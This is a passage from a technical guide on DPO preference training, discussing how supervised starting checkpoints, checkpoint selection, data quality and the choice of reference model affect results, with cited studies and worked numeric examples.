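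*Insights into Alignment* (2024) found that DPO on Mistral also depended on the supervised stage. Two other preference methods, KTO and CPO, scored about as well on MT-Bench without that stage as with it, so the dependence may come more from DPO's loss than from preference training in general. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO alone often fails to beat supervised training alone on larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B. ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one stage, seemed to depend less on a supervised start.

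*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* reports a case where the supervised stage hardly mattered. The study trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Each preference pair used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

| Training | Best checkpoint | Accuracy |
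|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | epoch 9 of 10 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | epoch 7 of 10 | 89.46% |
| 3 supervised epochs, then DPO | DPO epoch 9 of 10 | 89.77% |
| 9 supervised epochs, then DPO | DPO epoch 5 of 6 | 90.05% |

The best combination beat supervised training alone by 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set, with only one run per setting. Even so, DPO could plausibly do without a supervised start here because there are only two possible labels. Making the wrong label less probable makes the right one more probable, so the pairs contain the same information as the labels. With free-form answers, making a rejected answer less probable can make any other text more probable, not necessarily the preferred answer.

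The same study shows that a weaker starting checkpoint can gain more from DPO and still end up less accurate than a stronger one. The weaker checkpoint came from training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. DPO raised its accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%, a bigger gain than it gave the fully trained checkpoint, but the result was still worse than full supervised training without DPO.

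### What to fine-tune on

A developer who has the supervised model that generated the answer pairs can use it. Otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a pretrained model on the chosen answers, as they did for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. This brings the reference model closer to the unknown model that generated the data.

The example pair shows why that closeness matters. The supervised checkpoint gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −120 and −116, a margin of −4. Suppose that another checkpoint was trained on text in a different style and gives the tokens of both answers an average log-probability of −2. The answers have 100 and 80 tokens, so their log-probabilities are −200 and −160, and the margin is −40. This margin comes entirely from length, because the chosen answer has 20 more tokens and each lowers its log-probability by 2 on average.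 Under the simple assumptions used earlier, with a beta of 0.1, DPO would take about 65 times as long to bring the pair to a tie from this checkpoint as from the supervised one.

Making both answers more probable therefore shrinks the margins that come from length alone. Chen and colleagues found that it doesn't teach the model which answer is better, so DPO still has to do that.

The advice can also do harm when the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered UltraFeedback to remove answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. Fine-tuning the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5. Imitating the chosen answers lowered the model to their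 level, but DPO still learned something useful from comparing two poor answers.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers suits a pretrained model, or a checkpoint that writes clearly worse answers than the dataset contains. If the starting model is instruction-tuned and already good, but the downloaded pairs are mediocre, it is safer to skip that step or to have the model write new answers for a judge to compare. In either case, some pairs should stay out of supervised training. A model that has memorised the chosen answers will give them very high probabilities, so it will seem good at ranking pairs only because it has already seen the chosen answer in each.

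### How far supervised training fixes a model's values

Supervised data also shapes what a model tends to say on contested questions, even when nobody chose the data for that purpose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked this effect during the training of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each saved checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers per question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or took a neutral position on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

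When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. These shifts match the most common stances in the datasets. Of the relevant examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

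Preference training on UltraFeedback then moved these stances much less. With DPO, the probability of a neutral stance fell by 0.13 on abortion, 0.12 on immigration and 0.10 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from all the preference methods as minimal, which understates some of their results. SimPO, for instance, raised support on climate change by 0.27. The description fits DPO better, though a shift of 0.13 on abortion is not negligible.

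They suspected the data, because the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback usually differ in style and length but seldom in stance. To test this, they had Qwen 2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answers were labelled as chosen, DPO strongly amplified the support that the supervised model already showed. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model partway towards opposition but didn't make it the dominant stance.

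The odds formula explains this asymmetry better than Bhatia and colleagues' claim that the DPO gradient is strongest when the reference already gives the chosen answer a high probability. Their claim can't be right at the start of a standard run, where every pair has a relative margin of 0 and so the same weight. DPO multiplies the reference's odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap and beta, so the same factor that makes a common stance dominant may only make a rare one less rare. Short training adds to the effect, since the policy has to change more when the stance starts out rare.

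A developer who cares about a model's stance on a subject or how it refuses requests should therefore address this in the supervised data. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up on Google's Gemini that found the same pattern for safety properties. DPO can still help if the two responses in each pair differ in that respect, and reading a few dozen pairs is a quick way to check.

### Why the lowest validation loss can mislead

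Supervised training usually produces several checkpoints, and practitioners commonly choose the one with the lowest validation loss, the average negative log-probability of held-out demonstrations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select Before Use* that this checkpoint is often a poor start for DPO, because supervised training rewards imitation whereas preference training needs a model that can tell good answers from bad ones.

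The example pair shows how a checkpoint with lower validation loss can still rank two answers incorrectly. Checkpoint A gives the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −120 and −116, while checkpoint B gives them −125 and −129. If the chosen answer were a validation demonstration, A would have the lower loss on it because A gives it a higher probability. But B already ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of +4, while DPO has to raise A's margin by 4 to reach a tie. Validation loss can't detect this difference because it is calculated without the rejected answer.

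Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a score that estimates, without any training, how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. On the Zephyr recipe, the checkpoint it selected improved length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 16.8%. Typical gains are smaller, but even a third of this one would exceed what most changes to a preference loss achieve. The selected model was both the starting point and the reference, so the gain could have come from either role.

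Choosing by validation loss can give the wrong checkpoint even when no DPO follows, as studies of agents (models that act in several steps with tools) show. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained models to imitate a stronger model's demonstrations on questions that take several searches to answer. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded validation curve, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint with the best success rate always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by validation loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss reached its minimum near step 600 of 1,396 and then rose, but two of the three training variants with several tested checkpoints were most accurate at the final step.

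Overconfidence probably explains much of this. As a model trains for longer, it becomes more confident in every token, and its few confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Its output depends mostly on its top choices, which can keep improving at the same time.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best benchmark score is also risky, at least before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on demonstrations for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then applied GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. Longer supervised training led to steadily worse final models. The peak chance of solving a problem in ten attempts fell from 0.81 to 0.48, averaged over three seeds, and checkpoints that scored higher before GRPO tended to score lower after it.

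The cause they identify is a loss of variety. If each answer in a group of $g$ succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the training signal within the group is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

For groups of eight, this is 0.22 when $p$ is 0.5 but under 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. An overtrained model gives nearly the same answer every time, so on a problem it can't solve, all eight attempts usually fail and there is nothing to reinforce. DPO on downloaded pairs avoids this failure because it doesn't sample from the model. DPO is still affected if the checkpoint generates the pairs, because eight near-identical answers make poor pairs.

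### A selection procedure

The best starting checkpoint can't be identified from a single number, so it makes sense to screen the candidates with tests that need little compute, then try DPO on those that pass. The candidates might be the checkpoints from the end of each supervised epoch, plus the one with the lowest validation loss.

Screening takes one pass of each checkpoint over about 1,000 held-out pairs. Three useful measures can be computed from the checkpoint's log-probabilities. The first is the average log-probability per token of both answers, which shows how well the checkpoint predicts them. The second is the share of pairs it ranks correctly by total log-probability, which is what DPO uses. The third is the same share by average log-probability per token, which removes most of the effect of length. The rewards that a DPO trainer logs can't be used for screening, because they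 are zero on every pair when a model serves as its own reference. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 1.6 points, so small differences are not enough to rule out a checkpoint.

Comparing the checkpoint with the pretrained model also shows what supervised training has added. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) shows mathematically that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward, in the same framework as DPO. This suggests using the change in an answer's log-probability since pretraining as a rough score. If the pretrained model gave the chosen and rejected answers in the example −150 and −141, supervised training raised them by 30 and 25, so it favoured the chosen answer by 5 even though the final margin is still −4. Long answers are improbable under both models, so subtracting one log-probability from the other removes much of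 the effect of length.

None of these screening scores has enough evidence behind it to be used alone. Two or three of the best candidates should each get a short DPO trial on the same pairs in the same order. Ten thousand pairs in batches of 128 take 78 updates, which is usually enough to see whether the model is improving. If the budget allows, running each candidate with a second seed gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

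Comparing each trained model with its own starting checkpoint shows whether DPO is helping, and comparing the trained models with each other shows which one to keep. Both comparisons are needed because, as the LoRA result above shows, the candidate with the largest gain may not produce the best final model. DPO's validation loss is a poor guide to either question, partly because it starts at 0.693 for every candidate and measures each one against a different reference.

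The judging should rely on prompts that were not used to select the checkpoint, because reusing the selection prompts biases the winner's score upward. If five checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.3 points, the highest will on average look 1.5 points better than it is. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this bias by evaluating the selected checkpoints on independent items, after varying the amount of validation data used to select them.

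A short trial can also mislead, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first doesn't always end up best. When two candidates are close, either both should go through the full run, or the one with better general abilities should be chosen, since DPO is unlikely to add those abilities.

### Whether a strong checkpoint can still gain

Geng and colleagues' "delta learning hypothesis" is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are mediocre. If so, DPO may still improve a carefully trained supervised checkpoint, even when the answers in the pairs are no better than the checkpoint's own.

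The simplest experiment counts bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed (6.1), and when the chosen answer had fewer than the rejected one, it fell to 1.1. In the 81.1 case, the model had learned to add headings and wrote far more than any answer in the training data contained. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can greatly amplify an unintended difference between the two answers.

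The larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised checkpoint of a strong open model. The chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a model about as good as that checkpoint on average, and the rejected answers from the 1.5B version. DPO raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was made with much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a third of the improvement, but accuracy on the MATH benchmark also rose from 31.2 to 42.6. The method also improved a second checkpoint, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0.

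Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also helped, mainly when it was well below the starting checkpoint's, but added little once it reached that level.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently raised performance, but varying the rejected answers while keeping the chosen ones fixed changed it little. Performance also rose when they improved both answers but kept the gap in quality between them constant, which most directly challenges the idea that the gap is what counts.

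Their theory is less hostile to delta learning than their conclusion. If the chosen answers follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones an independent distribution $\pi_l$, they prove that the DPO optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO can improve a checkpoint even when both the chosen and the rejected answers are worse than the checkpoint's own. Suppose that answers are either correct or incorrect, and that the checkpoint is right 70% of the time, the chosen answers 50% and the rejected answers 40%. The odds of a correct answer are then 1.5 times as high among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. At a beta of 1, the optimum multiplies the checkpoint's odds by 1.5, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 78%. At a beta of 0.1, it multiplies them by $1.5^{10}$, or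 about 58, which raises accuracy to 99%.

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. They point out that the optimum equals the chosen distribution, $\pi_w$, when beta is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers. But with a smaller beta or weaker rejected answers, the optimum can go well past the chosen distribution, as it does in the example and in the experiment with headings.

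Their argument that rejected answers matter less is sounder. Two sets of rejected answers that differ only where chosen answers are rare, such as two sets with different kinds of terrible answers, lead to similar policies because the ratio there is small in both cases.

The two findings are compatible if the quality of the chosen answers matters most while they are worse than the checkpoint's own, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers matters most after that. The plateau Geng and colleagues found suggests this, but they compared the best dataset for each source of chosen answers, so the gap varied along with the quality. Pan and colleagues held the gap constant and found that better chosen answers kept helping, which still needs explaining. The safe choice for a developer is to use chosen answers at least about as good as the checkpoint's own and rejected answers that are clearly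 worse.

A quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not always improve the checkpoint. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs with a chosen answer from the 72B Qwen model and a rejected answer from the 32B or 14B model left the checkpoint worse than before. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers were so much better than the checkpoint's own that making them less likely removed good behaviour.

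How much room a good checkpoint has left is harder to say. Geng and colleagues' theoretical model, a simple classifier that learns from two weak teachers, gives a useful hint. Its useful signal is proportional to

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the truth, with 1 as a perfect match. A student at 0.6, which classifies 70% of cases correctly, keeps 64% of the full signal. One at 0.9, which classifies 86% correctly, keeps only 19%. The student can overtake both teachers, but each step helps less as it improves, and the noise from errors that the two teachers don't share becomes relatively more important.

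Results on recent models fit that pattern. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models for formal reasoning that software can check, compares each DPO model with its own supervised checkpoint. At 4 billion parameters, both models solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, the DPO model alone solved another 25, and the supervised model alone solved another 8. DPO mainly improved consistency. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the share of answers that passed verification by 4.6 percentage points but added only 7 solved problems. A benchmark that counts a problem as solved after one success in several attempts would have missed most of the benefit.

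*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a case with even less change. After supervised training on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback, one 8-billion-parameter model reached a preference accuracy between 49.0% and 49.6% with every method, averaged over five seeds. The paper attributes this to the supervised model having already captured most of the preferences. An accuracy just below 50% is odd evidence for that explanation, and the result is equally consistent with training that taught the model very little. Comparing each trained model with its starting checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations.

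### When DPO makes the model worse

When a model scores lower after DPO than before, the cause is often something other than the starting checkpoint. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent example. Instella-MoE is an open mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 64 small networks called experts and a router sends each token to six of them. It has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion for each token.

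Liu and colleagues applied DPO to a carefully prepared supervised checkpoint. Following the delta learning idea, they took the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Training converged, but the model scored below the supervised checkpoint on benchmarks. The same recipe did not lower the scores of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. This suggested that the cause was something specific to the experts rather than the pairs or the loss.

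The problem came from load balancing, which keeps the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts. Instella-MoE balances the load with a small extra loss and a bias on each expert's routing score that changes by a fixed 0.001 between steps. Both settings came from earlier stages with far higher learning rates. The peak learning rate for DPO was $8 \times 10^{-8}$, 1,250 times lower than in supervised training, so the weights barely moved while the biases kept changing at the same rate as before. Over the roughly 440 updates of the DPO run, a bias that always moved in the same direction would have shifted by about 0.44.

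To confirm the diagnosis, Liu and colleagues compared the routing with that of the supervised model. The top expert changed for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. With it off, DPO also improved helpfulness without damaging reasoning. They switched off both mechanisms together, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the harm.

Neither the loss curve nor the check for an initial loss of 0.693 would have revealed this fault. The policy and reference are identical before the first update, and their routing diverges only afterwards. A better test is to run DPO for a few dozen steps with the learning rate set to zero. The resulting model should be identical to the starting checkpoint, and any difference means that something other than the DPO gradient is changing it. This test should have revealed Instella-MoE's moving biases at once, but it would not have revealed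 the extra loss, which acts through the gradient.

A second control is to run the same code on a checkpoint and dataset with a known result, such as Tülu-3-8B-SFT and its original preference data, where DPO should add several points. If that run also fails, the set-up is at fault. If it succeeds, the developer can train the Tülu checkpoint on the new pairs and the new checkpoint on the Tülu pairs. A drop in scores on the new pairs with both checkpoints suggests a data problem like the one with the 72B answers. If the new checkpoint instead gets worse on both sets of pairs, and it has the same architecture as the Tülu model and suitable settings, that is good evidence that the checkpoint itself is a poor starting point.

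## Deciding which model to hold as the reference

The reference can be a copy of the starting checkpoint, the same checkpoint with some of its margins corrected, a larger model, or a model that has already been through preference training. The loss uses only the reference's margin on each pair, so a model can write far better answers than the policy and still make a poor reference.

### What a separate reference changes

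Write $m_0$ for the policy margin before training and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference margin. The gradient weight on a pair at the first step is

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_0)\big)$$

If the reference is a copy of the starting checkpoint, both models give the chosen answer the same margin over the rejected one, so every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5. With a separate reference, the weights differ between pairs from the first step. A pair's weight is above 0.5 if the reference gives the chosen answer a larger margin than the policy does, and below 0.5 if it gives a smaller one.

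For the example pair, where the policy starts at a margin of −4, the first-step weights are:

| Reference margin | Weight at beta 0.01 | Weight at beta 0.1 | Weight at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| −4 (the starting checkpoint) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The margin of −40 comes from the model in the previous section that penalises long answers. With that model as the reference and a beta of 1, the pair effectively drops out of training. At a beta of 0.01, the choice of reference hardly affects the first step. Depending on beta, the same reference can therefore adjust the pairs' weights slightly or switch pairs on or off, so each reference needs its own beta.

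Changing the reference also changes the optimal policy. With a reward gap of 1 and a beta of 0.1, replacing a reference margin of −4 with one of +2 raises the optimal policy's margin from +6 to +12. At a beta of 1, the same change raises it from −3 to +3, so the optimal policy now ranks the pair correctly.

When the reference is not the starting checkpoint, beta also no longer controls how far the policy moves from where it started. It still penalises distance from the reference, so a high beta pulls the policy towards a different model. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its own starting weights, so only the low learning rate and the short run do that.

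Finally, the first loss is no longer 0.693, so the developer needs another way to check the set-up. They can compute the margins of the starting checkpoint ($m_0$) and the reference ($m_{\mathrm{ref}}$) on the first batch, average $-\log \sigma(\beta(m_0 - m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ over the pairs, and compare the result with the first logged loss. They can also run one step beforehand with the starting checkpoint as its own reference, which should still give 0.693. If it doesn't, something other than the new reference is at fault.

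Keeping the starting checkpoint as the reference avoids all these complications. Its known drawback is premature satisfaction on pessimistic pairs, which is mild at a low beta. A different reference has to improve the results enough to justify the extra work.

### A stronger outside model

The best-known test is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024; Findings of NAACL 2025). Liu and colleagues took two supervised 7B checkpoints, Zephyr's Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B (derived from Llama 2), and trained each on UltraFeedback with three references in turn: itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table gives each combination's best length-controlled win rate across five values of beta.

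| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama-3-70B is by far the strongest of the models compared, with a win rate of 34.40 against 20.55 for Mistral-Instruct. Yet it did slightly worse as a reference for Mistral-7B than the unimproved supervised checkpoint. Using Mistral-Instruct as the reference raised Mistral-7B's score by 4 points but left Tulu with a lower score than it had before DPO.

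Only some of these differences are large enough to interpret. The 4-point gain is roughly two standard errors, and Tulu's gain of 0.71 with Llama-3-70B is about half a standard error. The evidence that a stronger reference can help therefore comes mostly from one cell of the table.

Even in that cell, the trained model scored 20.25, just under its reference's 20.55, so a developer could have done as well by using Mistral-Instruct unchanged. Starting DPO from the stronger model might do better still. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO with the ordinary reference reached 22.6 from a Mistral supervised checkpoint and 35.1 from Mistral-Instruct-v0.2. The pairs also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the starting model. Still, when a better model of the right size is available, starting from it is the obvious thing to try. Using it only as a reference makes sense when it is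 too large to deploy or when the developer has to keep the existing weights for some other reason.

### What "compatible" might mean

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, and suggest that compatibility comes from a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral-7B and Mistral-Instruct share a base model, and Tulu and Llama-3-70B both belong to the Llama family. However, Tulu is built on Llama 2, which is not especially close to Llama 3, since Meta trained the two on different data with different tokenisers. They also arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, which cover four combinations of models and include one gain within the noise. They never measure compatibility. They mention KL divergence as a possible measure but expect estimates of it to be too noisy, and they call for better tools.

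A reference with a different tokeniser can work because the standard loss uses only the total log-probability of each answer, which can be computed with any tokeniser. But a trainer that feeds the same token IDs to both models will produce meaningless results, so the developer has to score the answers separately, with the reference's own tokeniser and prompt template, and store the scores.

A small test in another paper fits the family explanation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, ran DPO on UltraFeedback from two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. They report the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks:

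| Reference | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| Starting checkpoint | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel's 7B model, after DPO | 70.13 | 69.72 |

An aligned 7B reference beat a much larger one both times. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that earlier preference training matters more than size. But the Intel model, like the models being trained, derives from Mistral 7B, while SOLAR-0-70B derives from Llama 2, so the shared base model could explain the result just as well. The benchmarks score fixed answers by their log-probability, so they don't show whether the trained models write better replies.

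Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, provide the best evidence against the family explanation. They trained one policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families. Six of the seven, including the policy's own starting checkpoint, led to similar ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. Only Phi-3-Medium did clearly worse, and it also had the largest wrong margins on these data. How well a reference ranked the pairs itself correlated only weakly with how well the trained policy did, at 0.25 on SafeRLHF, a set of safety pairs, and 0.06 on UltraFeedback, where the standard error was 0.31.

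Wu and Echarghaoui have too little evidence to conclude that a reference is mainly a check on grammatical coherence and that nearly any one will do. They used 5,000 training pairs and three to five seeds, and they did not measure the answers the models write. They may also disagree with Liu and colleagues because they divide each log-probability by the answer's length, which removes the margin that comes from length alone.

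The model with the margin of −40, which gives every token a log-probability of −2, shows how much that could matter. In ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.1, it nearly removes the example pair from the first step because the chosen answer is longer. When the chosen answer is shorter, the margin is large and positive, and the pair's weight tends to rise. Training would then favour short answers whatever their quality. Dividing by length gives the same model a margin of exactly 0 on every such pair, which removes the distortion. If incompatibility is mostly this length effect, models from the same family would be safer references because they give the training answers similar probabilities per token. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

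A developer can look for the problem before training by scoring 1,000 pairs with both models, which gives two margins for each pair. If the gap between the margins closely follows the difference in answer length, the reference will mostly reweight the data by length. If the gap is so large that the formula above puts most weights near 0 or 1, using that reference will discard part of the dataset. Neither finding proves that the run will fail, but both checks take little compute and are more informative than the reference's benchmark score.

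Larger references did help in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025). On Arena-Hard, a 0.5B policy trained with a 10B reference won 22.5% of comparisons, against 14.5% with a 0.5B reference. A 3B policy won 26.9% with a 33B reference and 17.9% with a 3B one. These gains are far bigger than any in Liu and colleagues' table, but they don't come from ordinary DPO. Dong's method keeps only the 40% of tokens on which the policy and the reference disagree most in the useful direction, so the reference also affects which tokens are used in training. A distillation baseline with the same large models reached 20.3% for the 0.5B policy and 24.7% for the 3B one, so much of the benefit may come from learning from a bigger model. Dong withholds the models' names, so we can't tell whether they were related.

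Combining several references has done badly so far. On SafeRLHF, a single reference other than Phi-3 beat every mixture that Wu and Echarghaoui tried. On UltraFeedback, one mixture came out slightly ahead, but within the error bars, and some of the others failed numerically within the first few batches. There is also little theoretical reason to expect mixtures to do better. If the objective penalises a weighted sum of KL divergences from several references, the exact solution is the same as for a single reference whose log-probabilities are the weighted average of theirs, up to a constant that cancels. For example, equally weighting references with margins of −4 and +2 is equivalent to using one reference with a margin of −1.

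### A reference made from the developer's own pairs

A developer without a suitable outside model can make a reference by running preference training on the starting checkpoint. This model shares the policy's base, tokeniser and style, which avoids most compatibility problems. The two main proposals, sDPO and Pre-DPO, use this kind of reference differently.

In sDPO, Kim and colleagues split the preference data into parts and run DPO on each in turn. The model from one step becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next, so every step begins at a loss of 0.693, as in ordinary DPO. Only the first step uses the original supervised checkpoint as the reference. They start with the dataset whose pairs the model already ranks most accurately, about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca, and continue with about 60,000 from UltraFeedback.

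A supervised version of SOLAR 10.7B averaged 69.51 on the four multiple-choice benchmarks before preference training, 72.67 after ordinary DPO on all the pairs at once, and 74.31 after sDPO. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, accounts for about 70% of the difference between DPO and sDPO. On EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding through written answers, the DPO model scored 61.02 and the sDPO model scored 68.83.

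The order of the data is a more likely explanation for the gain than the better reference, which Kim and colleagues credit. When they divided the pairs at random and still updated the reference between steps, the average was 72.56, marginally below ordinary DPO. If updating the reference caused the gain, the random split should have improved on ordinary DPO too. The paper doesn't include a run with the same data order and a fixed reference, which would settle the question.

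They argue that a better reference should help because the reference margin is a lower bound that the policy learns to exceed. The loss does push hardest while the policy's margin is below the reference's, but it doesn't enforce a bound, and a short run can end with the policy's margin still well below the reference's.

Pre-DPO keeps the improved reference but returns to the original starting weights. The procedure of Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, has four steps:

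1. Choose a preference loss for the first run, either DPO with the starting checkpoint as its reference or SimPO with no reference.
2. Train the starting checkpoint on the preference pairs with that loss.
3. Freeze the resulting model and make it the reference.
4. Go back to the original starting checkpoint and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the new reference.

Pan and colleagues interpret the reference as a way of weighting examples. If the first run raised the example pair's margin from −4 to +2, the pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.65 at a beta of 0.1. A pair whose margin didn't move in the first run starts at 0.50, and one whose margin fell by 6 starts at 0.35. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs the model learned in the first run and less to pairs that conflicted with the rest of the data.

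They tuned beta and the learning rate separately for each method and tested four starting models. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO model as reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
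| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain over the first run was 2.5 points in the table and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Several individual gains are within the noise, but all eight in the table are positive, which is much better evidence than one 4-point difference. On Arena-Hard, seven of the eight were positive. The longer training doesn't seem to explain the gains. Two epochs of ordinary DPO, which took about as much compute as the two runs of Pre-DPO, gave the Llama models 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO.

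The final scores also track the reference closely. For the supervised Qwen model, the SimPO-trained reference led to a score of 37.2 and the DPO-trained one to 27.4, though the starting weights, preference pairs and final loss were the same. Every model finished 1 to 5 points above its reference. The reference therefore seems to act less as a way of reweighting examples and more as a target, which the policy roughly matches and then slightly exceeds. Both descriptions can be true, because a pair keeps more than half of the maximum weight until the policy's margin catches up with the reference's. But treating the reference as a target is more useful in practice, because it suggests choosing the best model the first run can produce, whichever loss is used to train it.

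Liu and colleagues had tried the same design earlier, in an appendix. They used their best DPO-trained Mistral, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a second run from the original checkpoint, and the resulting model scored 16.75. This improvement is consistent with Pre-DPO, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

Some of the supporting analysis in the Pre-DPO paper is weak. Pan and colleagues report that the average weight on the training pairs is higher at the end of Pre-DPO than at the end of DPO, and read this as better use of the data. A reference with higher margins makes a higher weight almost inevitable, so this finding adds little. They also split UltraFeedback into halves to test whether a reference works best on the pairs it learned from. When they trained on the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, a reference trained on the other half gave 12.9, and one trained on the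 same half gave 13.9. On the second half, the scores were 13.9, 13.8 and 14.1. The same-half reference scored highest both times, but on the second half it beat ordinary DPO by only 0.2, and the other-half reference scored slightly below ordinary DPO.

Kim and colleagues consider it dangerous to train on pairs the reference has already seen. They measured their models' average reference margin on UltraFeedback after each training stage. It was −38.60 for the supervised checkpoint, −25.10 after the OpenOrca stage, and 84.35 after training on UltraFeedback itself, a jump large enough to suggest memorisation. If the final model were the reference for the original checkpoint at a beta of 0.1, it would put a weight of practically 1 on a pair with the average lead, so it would give no guidance on which pairs to emphasise. The developer of an outside model may not disclose its training data, so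 a public reference could have seen the pairs without its users knowing, though an average margin far above the policy's is a warning sign.

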